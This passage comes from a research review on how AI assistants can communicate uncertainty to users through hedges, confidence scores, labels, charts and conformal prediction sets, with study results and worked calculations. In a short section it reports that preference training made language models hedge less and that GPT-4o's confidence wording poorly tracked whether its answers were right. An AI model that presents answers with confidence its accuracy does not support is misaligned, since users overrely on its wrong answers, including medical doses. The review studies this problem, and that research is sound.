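Neither hedge came close to undoing the effect of seeing a wrong answer. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without it answered 64.7% correctly, and almost all of them searched the internet. With the AI, about a quarter or fewer searched, even in the hedged groups.

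When the AI was wrong, people in the group shown general hedges were right 32.8% of the time if the answer had no hedge and 48.0% if it had one. In the group shown first-person hedges, the figures were 43.6% and 52.0%. The first-person group therefore caught more unhedged mistakes than people who never saw a hedge, who were right 33.0% of the time. First-person hedges seem to have made people warier of the whole system, while general hedges seem to have affected mainly the answers that contained them.

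The second effect is more useful for an assistant that can tell which of its answers are doubtful, because users should still accept the other answers. However, this comparison was exploratory, and each hedged group had fewer than 100 people.

### Why an assistant that is wrong half the time favours any warning

Participants were right about 74% of the time on their own, while the AI was right only 50% of the time, so even a randomly placed hedge was likely to help if it led them to go back to a search engine.

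Suppose instead that the AI is right on nine questions in ten, and that people treat its right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment. With plain answers, their accuracy would be:

0.9 × 88.5% + 0.1 × 33.0% = 83.0%

The same calculation gives 86.0% with first-person hedges, 83.8% with general hedges and 76.6% without the AI. The group without the AI drops from first place to last. The advantage of first-person hedges over plain answers shrinks from nine points to three, and half of the remaining advantage comes from a small difference on questions the AI got right, which may be due to chance.

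The effect of an individual hedge can even become negative. In the general group, a hedge on a wrong answer raised accuracy by 15.2 points, but a hedge on a right answer lowered it by 11.7 points, from 94.8% to 83.1%. If *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, the average effect of a randomly placed hedge is:

15.2 × (1 − *p*) − 11.7 × *p*

At *p* = 0.5, this is a gain of 1.75 points. It falls to zero when *p* is about 0.57 and becomes a loss of nine points at *p* = 0.9. First-person hedges had smaller effects, with a gain of 8.4 points on wrong answers and a loss of three or four on right ones, so they break even when *p* is about 0.7.

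Putting hedges on the answers most likely to be wrong can turn a net loss into a net gain, but the gain is small when users accept most hedged answers anyway. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and puts a general hedge on ten. If six of the ten are wrong, users end up with about 0.4 more right answers in total. If the ten are chosen at random and one is wrong, users end up with about 0.9 fewer.

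The yes-or-no format also makes hedges look more useful than they would often be with other kinds of question. Anyone who rejects a wrong "yes" is left with "no", which is right. With the multiple-choice questions that Steyvers and colleagues used, people who doubted an answer still had to work out which of the others was right.

### An answer without a hedge sounds certain

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues isolated the effect of wording by hiding the answer. They showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities and only the opening of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's…". Participants chose either to rely on the reply or to look up the answer later.

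People relied on confident openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, but after a hedge they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. More importantly, they also relied nearly 90% of the time on openings that expressed no level of confidence, such as "The answer is", so leaving out a hedge had much the same effect as claiming to be certain. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, report that people rely on plain statements even more than on confident ones.

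The models also usually produced plain statements. Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that only 5% of answers contained any expression of confidence or doubt unless the prompt encouraged it.

Differences between the tasks explain much of why people seem to respond far more strongly to hedges here than in the medical experiment, where they gave the same answer as the AI on more than 70% of the hedged questions. In the capitals game, participants had only the opening words to go on and could look up the answer with a click. In the medical task, they saw a fluent explanation with links and then had to commit to an answer. Some of those who agreed with a hedged answer will also have checked it first and found it was right. The capitals game shows that people understand a hedge as a reason to check, but it doesn't show that they will check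 when checking takes work.

### What happens when hedges are wrong

Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds of a similar game and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. Players earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up.

For one group of players, the chatbot sounded confident only when it was right and hedged only when it was wrong, and they chose correctly 97% of the time. No current assistant separates its right and wrong answers that well, so this result is an upper limit on how well hedges could work.

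Another group saw five wrong answers worded confidently in the first 20 rounds. In the last 30 rounds the wording was always accurate, but on rounds with accurate wording these players still chose correctly only 86% of the time. They also relied on hedged answers slightly more often than people in the first experiment, even though every hedged answer was wrong.

The third group saw the opposite mistake, five right answers worded with hedges. They scored only 66% on the rounds with misleading wording but reached 98% on the later rounds, so false confidence did more lasting damage than false doubt. The groups were small, and Zhou and colleagues probably raised all of these scores by removing the worst-performing fifth of players to filter out careless ones.

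Models use few hedges, even though hedges are easy to understand. The same researchers traced this partly to training on people's preferences. Models hedged more often than they expressed certainty before this training, but less often afterwards. The researchers also tested an open reward model, which scores answers during training. On average, it gave plain statements 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

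The human choices used to train that reward model showed a much weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so the raters seem to have mildly disliked hedges rather than favoured certainty.

### How people read "likely"

Participants in the capitals game reacted consistently to strong expressions of certainty or doubt, but their reactions to phrases in between varied widely. Psychologists had found similar disagreement long before chatbots existed. Much of the best evidence comes from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, because they give everyday words official meanings. "Likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" above 90%, "unlikely" below 33%, and "very unlikely"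 below 10%.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave sentences from an IPCC report to 223 people at and around the University of Illinois and asked what probabilities the sentences were meant to convey. A quarter of them put "very likely" below 70%. Among people who saw the words without numbers beside them, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

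That second result would matter in a medical answer. If an assistant writes that a serious side effect is "very unlikely", meaning less than one chance in ten, a typical reader in this experiment would take it to mean one in three, and some patients might well stop taking a useful drug.

Letting people look up definitions helped only a little. When participants could open the IPCC's table of meanings at any time, 13.5% of the ranges they gave for these four terms fell entirely within the official ones, compared with 6.1% for participants without the table. Printing the numbers beside each word worked better, reducing the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. Budescu and colleagues say such words create an "illusion of communication" because people assume everyone else understands the words the same way.

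Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten (1989) note that people give very different numbers to the same phrase, but each person is fairly consistent, so the differences aren't just careless answering. One tenant may always take "you are likely to get your deposit back" to mean 60%, and another 85%. An assistant could in principle learn how each of them uses the word, but no single word will suit both.

A later survey, reported in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), found the same tendency around the world. The survey had almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages, and in every sample people read the IPCC's phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Budescu and his colleagues also redrew the official ranges to fit how Americans in the survey used the words. About 40% of estimates from Australian and British participants fell within the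 new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own. Definitions based on how people use the words therefore help, but most estimates still fell outside them.

### Whether models use the words as people do

Even if all readers agreed on what "very likely" means, an assistant might not use it for answers that are very likely to be right. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how people read such phrases with how GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used them. They collected people's numerical readings of 115 phrases from psychology research, then worked out a number for each phrase the model used when answering science questions.

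| Phrase | People's average reading | Number fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

The right-hand column gives the numbers that best predict whether answers containing each phrase were right. It doesn't show how GPT-4o understands the phrases, because nobody asked it what they mean. If a phrase always appears alone, its number is the share of answers containing it that were right, ignoring an adjustment that pulls the numbers for similarly spelled phrases together. For example, if 20 answers contained "very likely" and seven were right, the number would be 0.35.

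Taken at face value, the numbers mean that users would do better to believe GPT-4o when it writes "I think" than when it writes "very likely", the reverse of how people read those phrases. The table is better evidence that the wording was a poor guide to accuracy than of how poor it was, because the exact values may be unreliable. For example, a value of zero for "likely" would mean that every answer containing the word was wrong, but a small number of examples or some rescaling of the results could also produce it.

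Asking models directly gives a very different result. In Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 words and phrases. On average, the models ranked the words and phrases in the same order as people do and gave them similar values. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37. People are unusually divided on that word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50.

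The models came a little closer than people to using "likely" and "unlikely" as exact opposites, whose values would add up to 100. The models' averages added up to about 96, and people's to 85.

Together, the two papers suggest that models misuse hedging words more than they misinterpret them. A model can, when asked, say that "very likely" means about 85% and still write it beside answers that are usually wrong. Petridis and colleagues asked about the words on their own, not as part of answers to questions, so their results can't show whether newer models choose hedges more accurately than GPT-4o did. Even a model that interprets the words exactly as the average person does will mislead many users, because users' interpretations vary so widely.

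### How much doubt to express

The hedges in the medical experiment were all fairly strong. *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025) varied their strength. Its 156 participants played Codenames, a game in which players guess words from a clue, with help from a simulated LLM. The LLM's wording expressed low, medium or high uncertainty, from phrases like "I'm sure that" to ones like "It could be".

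Trust, satisfaction and performance were highest when the assistant expressed medium uncertainty, whether or not it was accurate. This fits the drop in trust intention in the medical experiment, since "I'm not sure, but I would guess" is closer to the doubtful end of the scale. A developer might conclude that an assistant should always sound mildly unsure.

That would be a mistake for medical or legal advice, where users need to know which answers to check. The finding that medium doubt raised trust even when the assistant was inaccurate is more a warning than a recommendation. Guessing words in a game is also quite different from checking a fact, because a player has to work from the clue and can't look up the answer.

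### Why the same hedge can have different effects

Later experiments found that people's response to a hedge also depends on which assistant uses it. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of trivia game but had each person play with several chatbots. People relied less on an answer hedged with a moderate phrase such as "I believe it's" when it came from a chatbot that usually sounded certain than when it came from one that usually sounded doubtful. They seem to judge a phrase against what they are used to hearing from that assistant.

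People relied on the chatbot about 10% more when a question involved calculation than when it concerned subjects such as law or philosophy, although the expressions of confidence were equally strong. Friendly openings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by only 1.7% on average. Reliance rose much more among people who came to see the friendlier chatbot as more competent, but this is a correlation, so the greeting may not have caused the increase.

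How people respond to a hedge also depends on the language. In the bilingual experiment by Rathi and colleagues, people played the trivia game in both English and another language they spoke. They were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge often in ordinary conversation, so a phrase like "I think" may be a weaker sign of doubt to them.

GPT-4o followed the same custom when the researchers told it to express its confidence in every answer. It used weak expressions in 59% of its Japanese answers and strong or moderate ones in 96% of its English answers. Japanese speakers' risk of overreliance stayed high despite the extra hedging, because they discounted the hedges more. An assistant that hedged most of its English answers might also lead its users to discount hedges, including the few on answers that give a wrong dose.

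## Confidence percentages and labels

Percentages avoid the main problem with hedges, which is that readers disagree widely about what probability a word like "likely" means. Readers all know that 85% is more than 60%, though they may still disagree about what the 85% refers to.

### What "85% confident" should mean

When a well-calibrated assistant says it is "85% confident", about 85 of every 100 answers with that score are right, but each answer, such as the parent's ibuprofen dose, is either right or wrong. The score doesn't reflect how serious a mistake would be, because a dose that is 5% too high and a dose that is ten times too high both count as wrong.

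Developers can get a confidence percentage by asking the model for one. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) prompted a model to write a whole number from 0 to 100 "based on how likely your answer is to be correct". The prompt also labels 70 "moderately confident", which isn't obviously the same as a 70% chance. The resulting confidence followed the model's commitment to its answer more than whether the answer was right. A user who takes such a score as the chance that the answer is right may therefore misread it, however well the display explains it.

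Labels such as "high confidence" hide the number, but someone still has to decide where "high" begins. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) notes that some researchers have treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium. The paper gives this as a reason to use labels, since users may disagree in the same way. But a user who sees only "high" can't tell whether it means 75% or 99%, a difference that matters for a drug dose.

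### What users take the score to mean

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people in the United States, aged 16 to 29, who used AI weekly or daily. The interviewers showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects and displaying its confidence in several ways, including as a percentage (85% or 30%).

All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they interpreted the score differently. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or faithful to the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

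These meanings call for different behaviour. Suppose a tenant asks about a rental deposit and gets a 20-sentence answer marked 85%. If 85% is the chance that the answer is right, there is a 15% chance that it is wrong. If it is the share of the answer that is accurate, three sentences are wrong and the tenant should try to find them. If it measures how closely the answer follows a source, even sentences that match the source could be wrong if the source is out of date. A tenant who thinks the chatbot has already checked the answer has little reason to check it again.

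Most of the eight young people interviewed preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, though some found them vague without an explanation of how the chatbot had calculated them. One 17-year-old said that for his own health he would want the score to be 100%. He also suggested marking the parts of an answer that need checking, instead of relying on one score for the whole. The sample is too small to show how common each of these views is.

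### What people say they want

The same researchers asked 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month how important it would be to know when a chatbot was not confident in its answer. The share who considered it important was 79% for health, 77% for law and 72% for financial decisions, compared with 59% for everyday needs such as recipes and 42% for role-playing and games.

Few people asked the chatbot for a confidence rating. This and comparing several chatbots were the two least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot gave. Showing confidence ratings automatically could therefore reach many users who would never ask for them.

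Almost 95% said they sometimes checked answers, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. People may overstate how often they check, since most of those who saw the AI's answers in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment did no search of their own.

### An experiment with 5,151 people

Warren and colleagues compared formats by showing each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot conversation on a phone. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a 2 kg block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a right answer and others saw a wrong one, such as a starting labetalol dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

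The screenshots came in six versions:

- no indicator at all
- a small label for high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing sources
- source icons with wording that suggested high or low confidence

The confidence level was unrelated to whether the answer was right, so some people saw the wrong dose with 85% beneath it and others saw it with 30%. Everyone had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds. They then rated the answer's accuracy, their trust in the chatbot and their overall impression of it, each on a five-point scale. After being told whether the answer was right, they rated their trust and overall impression again.

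The table covers everyone who saw some indication of confidence.

| | Perceived accuracy before the reveal | Change in trust after it | Change in overall impression after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 3.77 | −0.57 | −0.81 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 | −0.41 | −0.63 |
| Right answer | 3.77 | +0.45 | +0.43 |
| Wrong answer | 3.62 | −1.42 | −1.85 |

The displayed confidence changed perceived accuracy by about 0.15 points, almost exactly the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. Both effects were tiny. A 30% score should mean that an answer is probably wrong, yet participants still rated low-confidence answers well above the middle of the scale on average. That average combines all the formats, but the effect of low confidence did not differ significantly between them.

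Small labels produced the highest initial trust, followed by source icons and then percentages. Trust was only about 0.15 standard deviations higher with labels or source icons than with percentages, and no format differed significantly from showing nothing. The comparison with source icons is also a little unfair, because nobody in that group saw a low-confidence warning. The label and percentage groups both saw high and low versions, so this problem can't explain why labels did better than percentages. Perhaps "30%" sounds worse than "low", or "85%" is less reassuring than "high", but the experiment didn't test either explanation.

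People rated whether they had enough information to judge the answer. Source icons with confidence wording scored highest, averaging 3.50 compared with 3.34 for the bubble. Ratings did not differ significantly between high and low confidence.

Once people learned whether the answer was right, the differences in trust between formats disappeared. People who had seen a right answer now trusted the chatbot almost two standard deviations more than those who had seen a wrong one.

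Trust also fell more after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones, and the gap depended on whether the answer was right. Warren and colleagues conclude that a confident mistake reduces trust more than a correct answer given with low confidence. The people they interviewed likewise found correct but unconfident answers confusing and confident errors much more serious, and one said he would be "very mad" and would probably stop using AI. However, high confidence had raised trust slightly before the reveal, so trust had further to fall, which may explain part of the larger drop.

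People trusted medical answers less than answers on other topics, whatever the format. The researchers also suggest that confidence indicators had less effect on medical questions, but they found no significant difference between topics in how much the confidence level affected perceived accuracy.

The experiment measured participants' opinions of a screenshot. They couldn't open a source or ask a follow-up question, and they made no decision based on the answer. The experiment can't show whether a patient who sees "30%" is less likely to take the wrong dose, because even a small change in belief might lead some people to call a pharmacist.

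### Earlier experiments on decisions

Older experiments did measure decisions, but with simpler prediction systems rather than chatbots. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to guess from census details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person made 40 guesses and, after each one, could switch to an AI's prediction. Some saw a message that the prediction was "correct *N* times out of 10" for similar people. Participants earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

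When the AI's confidence was above 80%, people who saw the confidence score switched to the AI's prediction more often than people who didn't. At lower confidence levels, seeing the score made little difference to how often people switched. The final answers were no more accurate with scores than without them.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by noting that people and the AI found the same cases difficult. When the AI was confident, people had usually reached the same answer already, so switching to its answer gained them little. When it was unsure, they could rely on their own judgement, but it was less accurate than the AI's at every level of confidence. A low score is much more useful to someone who knows something the AI doesn't.

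In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), however, information about the AI's uncertainty improved people's decisions in tests on three datasets, including one on credit in Germany.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found almost the reverse of Zhang's result. Their 1,224 participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again. Some saw an AI with confidence scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and others saw one with scores between 0.8 and 1. Before anyone learned how the AI had performed, higher scores made people believe its predictions more, by about seven percentage points in one comparison. But the scores had no reliable effect on how often people followed the predictions or how much they said they trusted the AI.

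A single statement about the AI's overall accuracy influenced decisions more reliably. In the same comparison, people told that the AI was 90% accurate switched to its predictions 5.5 points more often than people told it was 60% accurate, although both groups saw the same predictions and scores.

One likely reason the results differ is that each of Zhang's participants saw the full range of scores and could use them to choose which predictions to follow. Each participant in the speed-dating experiment saw only fairly high scores or only fairly low ones. Because these scores varied little between predictions, they were mostly a second, vaguer indication of overall accuracy.

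Users also need to know how good their own judgement is. A prediction with 70% confidence is worth following if the user would be right 55% of the time alone, but not if the user would be right 80% of the time. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), researchers helped some participants bring their self-confidence closer to their actual accuracy. When they disagreed with the AI, these participants more often chose the answer with the higher confidence, whether it was their own or the AI's. But their overreliance on the AI did not fall significantly.

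### Percentages, frequencies and traffic lights

Zhang and colleagues used "times out of 10" because earlier research suggested that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a 5% chance as less likely or risky than 1 in 20, and 1 in 20 as less risky than 10 in 200. It recommends giving both a percentage and a frequency, such as "5%, or five out of every 100 people".

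An assistant could write "85%, meaning that about 85 of 100 answers like this one are right". This wording would balance the two impressions and make it harder to mistake the score for the percentage of the text that is accurate. Warren and colleagues recommend clearer explanations of what scores mean, but their experiment didn't test this kind of wording.

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared percentages and frequencies directly. The study asked 50 people, most of them young and highly educated, to decide whether each of 15 images of skin showed cancer. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. They were right 53% of the time on their own and 67% with the AI's help. The AI was right 80% of the time.

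One group saw no confidence score, another saw the AI's raw percentage, and a third saw a percentage the researchers had corrected to match the AI's accuracy more closely. The fourth group saw the corrected score as a frequency. For a score of 72%, they read that the AI would predict 72 of 100 similar samples to be benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. The 72 is 100 × 0.72, and the 51 is 72 × 0.72, rounded down.

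This message takes more work to read than "72%", and people didn't report understanding it any better. But this was the only group in which people switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was higher. Each group had only about a dozen people, so a few attentive participants could have produced much of the difference.

No format reduced overreliance. When people started with the right answer and the AI disagreed, 44% switched to the wrong one with no score, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the corrected percentage and 57% with the frequency. These differences were not statistically significant.

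The AI's three errors help explain why. Its raw confidence in them was 94%, 82% and 64%. Most people had first answered correctly on the two images with the higher scores, and those images accounted for 80 of the 86 times the AI's wrong answer could have led someone to abandon a right one. The 64% score gave the clearest warning, but 44 of the 50 people had already made the same mistake on that image. A clearer format can't prevent overreliance when a wrong answer has a high score.

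Colours are another alternative to numbers. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked 104 people to choose the right reply to customer emails from eight templates that an AI had ranked. One group saw a decimal score beside each template, and the other saw a traffic light. For two of the ten emails, the AI had ranked the correct reply second.

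| AI's first and second choices | Right with decimals | Right with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24, or yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
| 0.57 and 0.43, or yellow and yellow | 66% | 88% |

In the first email, the red light may have put people off the correct reply. In the second, the matching yellow lights may have encouraged them to compare the two replies, while people with decimals could pick the higher number. Markus and colleagues offer similar explanations but note that the emails may also have differed in difficulty. Two emails are too few to establish which format is better, but they show how much a label depends on where the designer puts the boundaries. The replies to the first email differed by 0.26 and got different colours, while the replies to the second differed by 0.14 and were both yellow.

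### When scores are too high or too low

The format matters less if the scores are wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this with 126 participants, who guessed which of three cities a photograph came from, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

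| | Average confidence 60% | Average confidence 70% | Average confidence 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of adopting the AI's advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy over people's first answers | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| People who noticed the scores were too low or too high | 29% | – | 26% |

Shifting the confidence scores ten points in either direction removed about 40% of the benefit people got from having the AI. When scores were too high, people accepted more wrong advice, and when they were too low, people rejected more correct advice. Most people in both groups thought the scores were about right, and they reported trusting the AI as much as the group that saw well-calibrated scores did.

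Warren and colleagues argue that confidence indicators may do better to err on the low side, because confident mistakes lose more trust. The photograph task gives a reason to be careful with this suggestion, since scores that were too low reduced the benefit at least as much as scores that were too high. The suggestion makes more sense for a drug dose, where following wrong advice can do far more harm than taking five minutes to check right advice.

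In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants during practice whether the scores were too high, too low or about right. Participants also learned whether each answer was correct. About three quarters of the people with miscalibrated scores now recognized the problem, but they trusted the AI's predictions less in general rather than mentally adding or subtracting ten points. People with the overconfident AI accepted less wrong advice but rejected more right advice, and the final results did not significantly improve. Correcting the scores therefore seems a better choice for developers than warning users that the scores are inaccurate.

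Fregosi and colleagues examined the same problem one answer at a time. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After choosing an answer, participants saw advice from a simulated AI, labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on ten of the 20 puzzles. In an earlier pilot, people working alone were right about 26% of the time, only slightly better than guessing.

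The researchers called a confidence label calibrated if it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, and miscalibrated if the reverse was true. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, seven had miscalibrated ones, and the other five had medium-confidence labels. People's accuracy rose by 20 points after advice with calibrated labels, but by only two points after advice with miscalibrated ones.

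Calibration usually describes many answers together, but in the puzzle experiment a "calibrated" label revealed whether each piece of advice was right. The 20-point gain is therefore closer to what people can gain when labels separate right advice from wrong almost perfectly than to what they would gain from a real assistant's scores.

The labels had a particularly strong effect when the advice was right. People who had started with a wrong answer were more likely than not to switch to the right one when the label was high, but much more likely to keep their wrong answer when it was low. When the advice was wrong, a high label led more people to abandon a right answer, although most still kept it. People also rated high-confidence advice as more useful, at 2.48 out of 4 compared with 1.87 for low-confidence advice.

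Across the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the average gain was:

(8 × 20 + 7 × 2) / 15 = 11.6 points

Fregosi and colleagues did not test a group that saw the advice without labels, so we can't tell whether people would have done better or worse with plain advice. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, and the puzzles with calibrated labels may have been easier. The experiment is strong evidence that people follow labels, but much weaker evidence that labels improve decisions overall.

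### Why scores affect puzzles more than opinions of chatbots

Labels changed many answers to logic puzzles but hardly changed how accurate people thought a chatbot was, partly because the researchers made different comparisons. Fregosi and colleagues compared labels that pointed towards the truth with labels that pointed away from it. The 0.15-point difference in the chatbot experiment is between high and low confidence, across both right and wrong answers. Comparing right answers marked high with wrong answers marked low would give a difference of roughly 0.3 points, about a third of a standard deviation.

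Participants in the puzzle experiment also saw 20 pieces of advice from the same AI, so they could notice that it was surer of some than others. People in the chatbot experiment each saw one answer. As with hedges, people may judge a score against the assistant's usual scores, and a single screenshot gives them nothing to compare it with. Warren and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the small effects they found.

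A chatbot's answer also gives users much more to judge than a confidence score. The physics answer included a formula and worked steps, and the labetalol answer gave a detailed range of doses and advised consulting a professional. Such details can make even a wrong answer convincing. The puzzle advice was just a suggested answer and a label, so someone who couldn't solve the puzzle had little besides the label to judge whether the suggestion was right.

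Finally, changing an answer is different from giving a rating. Someone who has half guessed among five options loses little by switching, so a small increase in belief may be enough to change their answer, though it would barely move a rating on a five-point scale. For a patient with a doubtful dose, the best response to a low confidence score is often to check the package leaflet, and neither experiment was designed to measure whether people would do that.

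## Ranges, lists of possible answers and charts

Users can tell from a confidence score of 60% that an answer may be wrong, but not what the right answer might be. People who doubt an answer often can't replace it with a better one, as Steyvers and colleagues found with exam questions. An assistant can help by showing alternatives as well as its best guess. It can give a range when the answer is a number, or a short list when it is something like a diagnosis.

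### Ranges and dot plots

Suppose someone choosing a health insurance plan asks what their medical costs will be next year, and the assistant estimates $2,500. A confidence score for that estimate makes little sense, because the costs will almost certainly not be exactly $2,500. The assistant can instead give a prediction interval, which is a range meant to contain the real figure at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. If the assistant's 90% intervals are well calibrated, about nine in ten of them will contain the actual costs.

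An interval of $500 to $8,000 shows how far off the estimate could be, but not which costs within it are most likely. A quantile dot plot does show this. To make one with 20 dots, the assistant divides its forecast into 20 equally likely slices, from the lowest costs to the highest, and draws a dot in the middle of each. Every dot is then a 5% chance:

| Under $1,000 | $1,000–2,000 | $2,000–3,000 | $3,000–4,000 | $4,000–5,000 | $5,000–8,000 | Over $8,000 |
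|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ●●● | ●●●●● | ●●●● | ●●● | ●● | ●● | ● |

Someone who can pay up to $5,000 can count three of the 20 dots above that amount, which means a 15% chance of costs they can't afford. The 90% interval covers the middle 18 dots.

*Subtleties of discretized density plots*, a post on a statistics blog, describes experiments on decisions such as when to leave for a bus, in which bus riders judged probabilities more consistently with dot plots. This gives dot plots an advantage over words like "likely", though consistent judgements can still be wrong.

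*Understanding Uncertainty* (Prabhudesai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studied how lay people interpret dot plots when valuing houses. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the result as qualitative evidence that seeing uncertainty can move people from rules of thumb to more analytical reasoning. That is encouraging, but more analytical reasoning doesn't necessarily produce better valuations.

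Charts can also confuse people who know the subject well. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) collected 44 comments from professionals about an uncertainty chart and its explanation, and only five were positive. One participant asked how the forecast uncertainty differed from the forecast. A note on how to read the chart didn't clear up the confusion.

### How to build a list that usually contains the right answer

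For a question with a fixed set of possible answers, an assistant can give a prediction set, a list that contains the right answer at a chosen rate. Split conformal prediction can produce these lists from any model that gives each possible answer a probability. It makes the list longer when the model is less certain. The simplest method, always listing the model's top three answers, would give a list of the same length whether the model is nearly certain or guessing.

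The developer first sets aside *n* questions with known answers that the model did not train on. Each one gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means the model did badly. If α is the acceptable error rate, the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and finds the cut-off:

*q* = the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

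For a new question, the list includes every answer whose own score is no higher than the cut-off:

list = all answers *y* for which 1 − *p*(*y*) ≤ *q*

The guarantee is then:

probability that the list contains the right answer ≥ 1 − α

Suppose a developer has nine past questions about rashes with known diagnoses, and wants lists that contain the right diagnosis at least 80% of the time. The sorted scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, the cut-off is the eighth score, 0.70, and each list will include every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 0.30.

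A new user then describes a rash, and the model gives eczema 0.48, psoriasis 0.33 and ringworm 0.12. The list is "eczema or psoriasis", the two diagnoses that reached 0.30. If the model had given eczema 0.91, the list would have been just "eczema". If no diagnosis had reached 0.30, the list would have been empty, a known quirk of this simple version.

If the new question is the same kind of question as the nine old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are put in order. In eight of those places it is no higher than the cut-off, so the list contains the right answer 80% of the time. The formula has *n* + 1 rather than *n* because the new question's score is counted too. Very small samples can't support strong guarantees. For example, a 95% list needs at least 19 past questions, because with fewer the formula gives a position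 beyond the last score.

The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a bad model produces long lists. It does require the old and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that the new one could just as well have been any of the old ones. If the developer's old questions were about adults' rashes and a parent asks about a baby's, the guarantee no longer applies.

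*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set isn't well defined, even when the guarantee holds. With calibrated probabilities, a patient can weigh a 48% chance of eczema against a 33% chance of psoriasis and the cost of treating each. The list "eczema or psoriasis" doesn't show which is more likely. The 80% is also an average over all the lists, so the chance that this one includes the right diagnosis could be higher or lower.

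### Whether lists help people choose

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 450 people and three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, and deciding what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. Participants worked alone, with the model's top three answers, or with a conformal list. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often, and told participants how often that was.

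People with conformal lists were more accurate than people with three-item lists on all three tasks. The last column gives the size of that advantage in standard deviations.

| Task | Model's first choice right | Average length of conformal list | Advantage over three-item lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 0.7 |

People gained most when the model was confident enough to list a single answer. When the researchers repeated the emotion task with another 50 people and slightly longer lists, averaging 2.77 items instead of 2.49, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People did about equally well in both versions with lists of the same length, but the second version had fewer single-answer lists.

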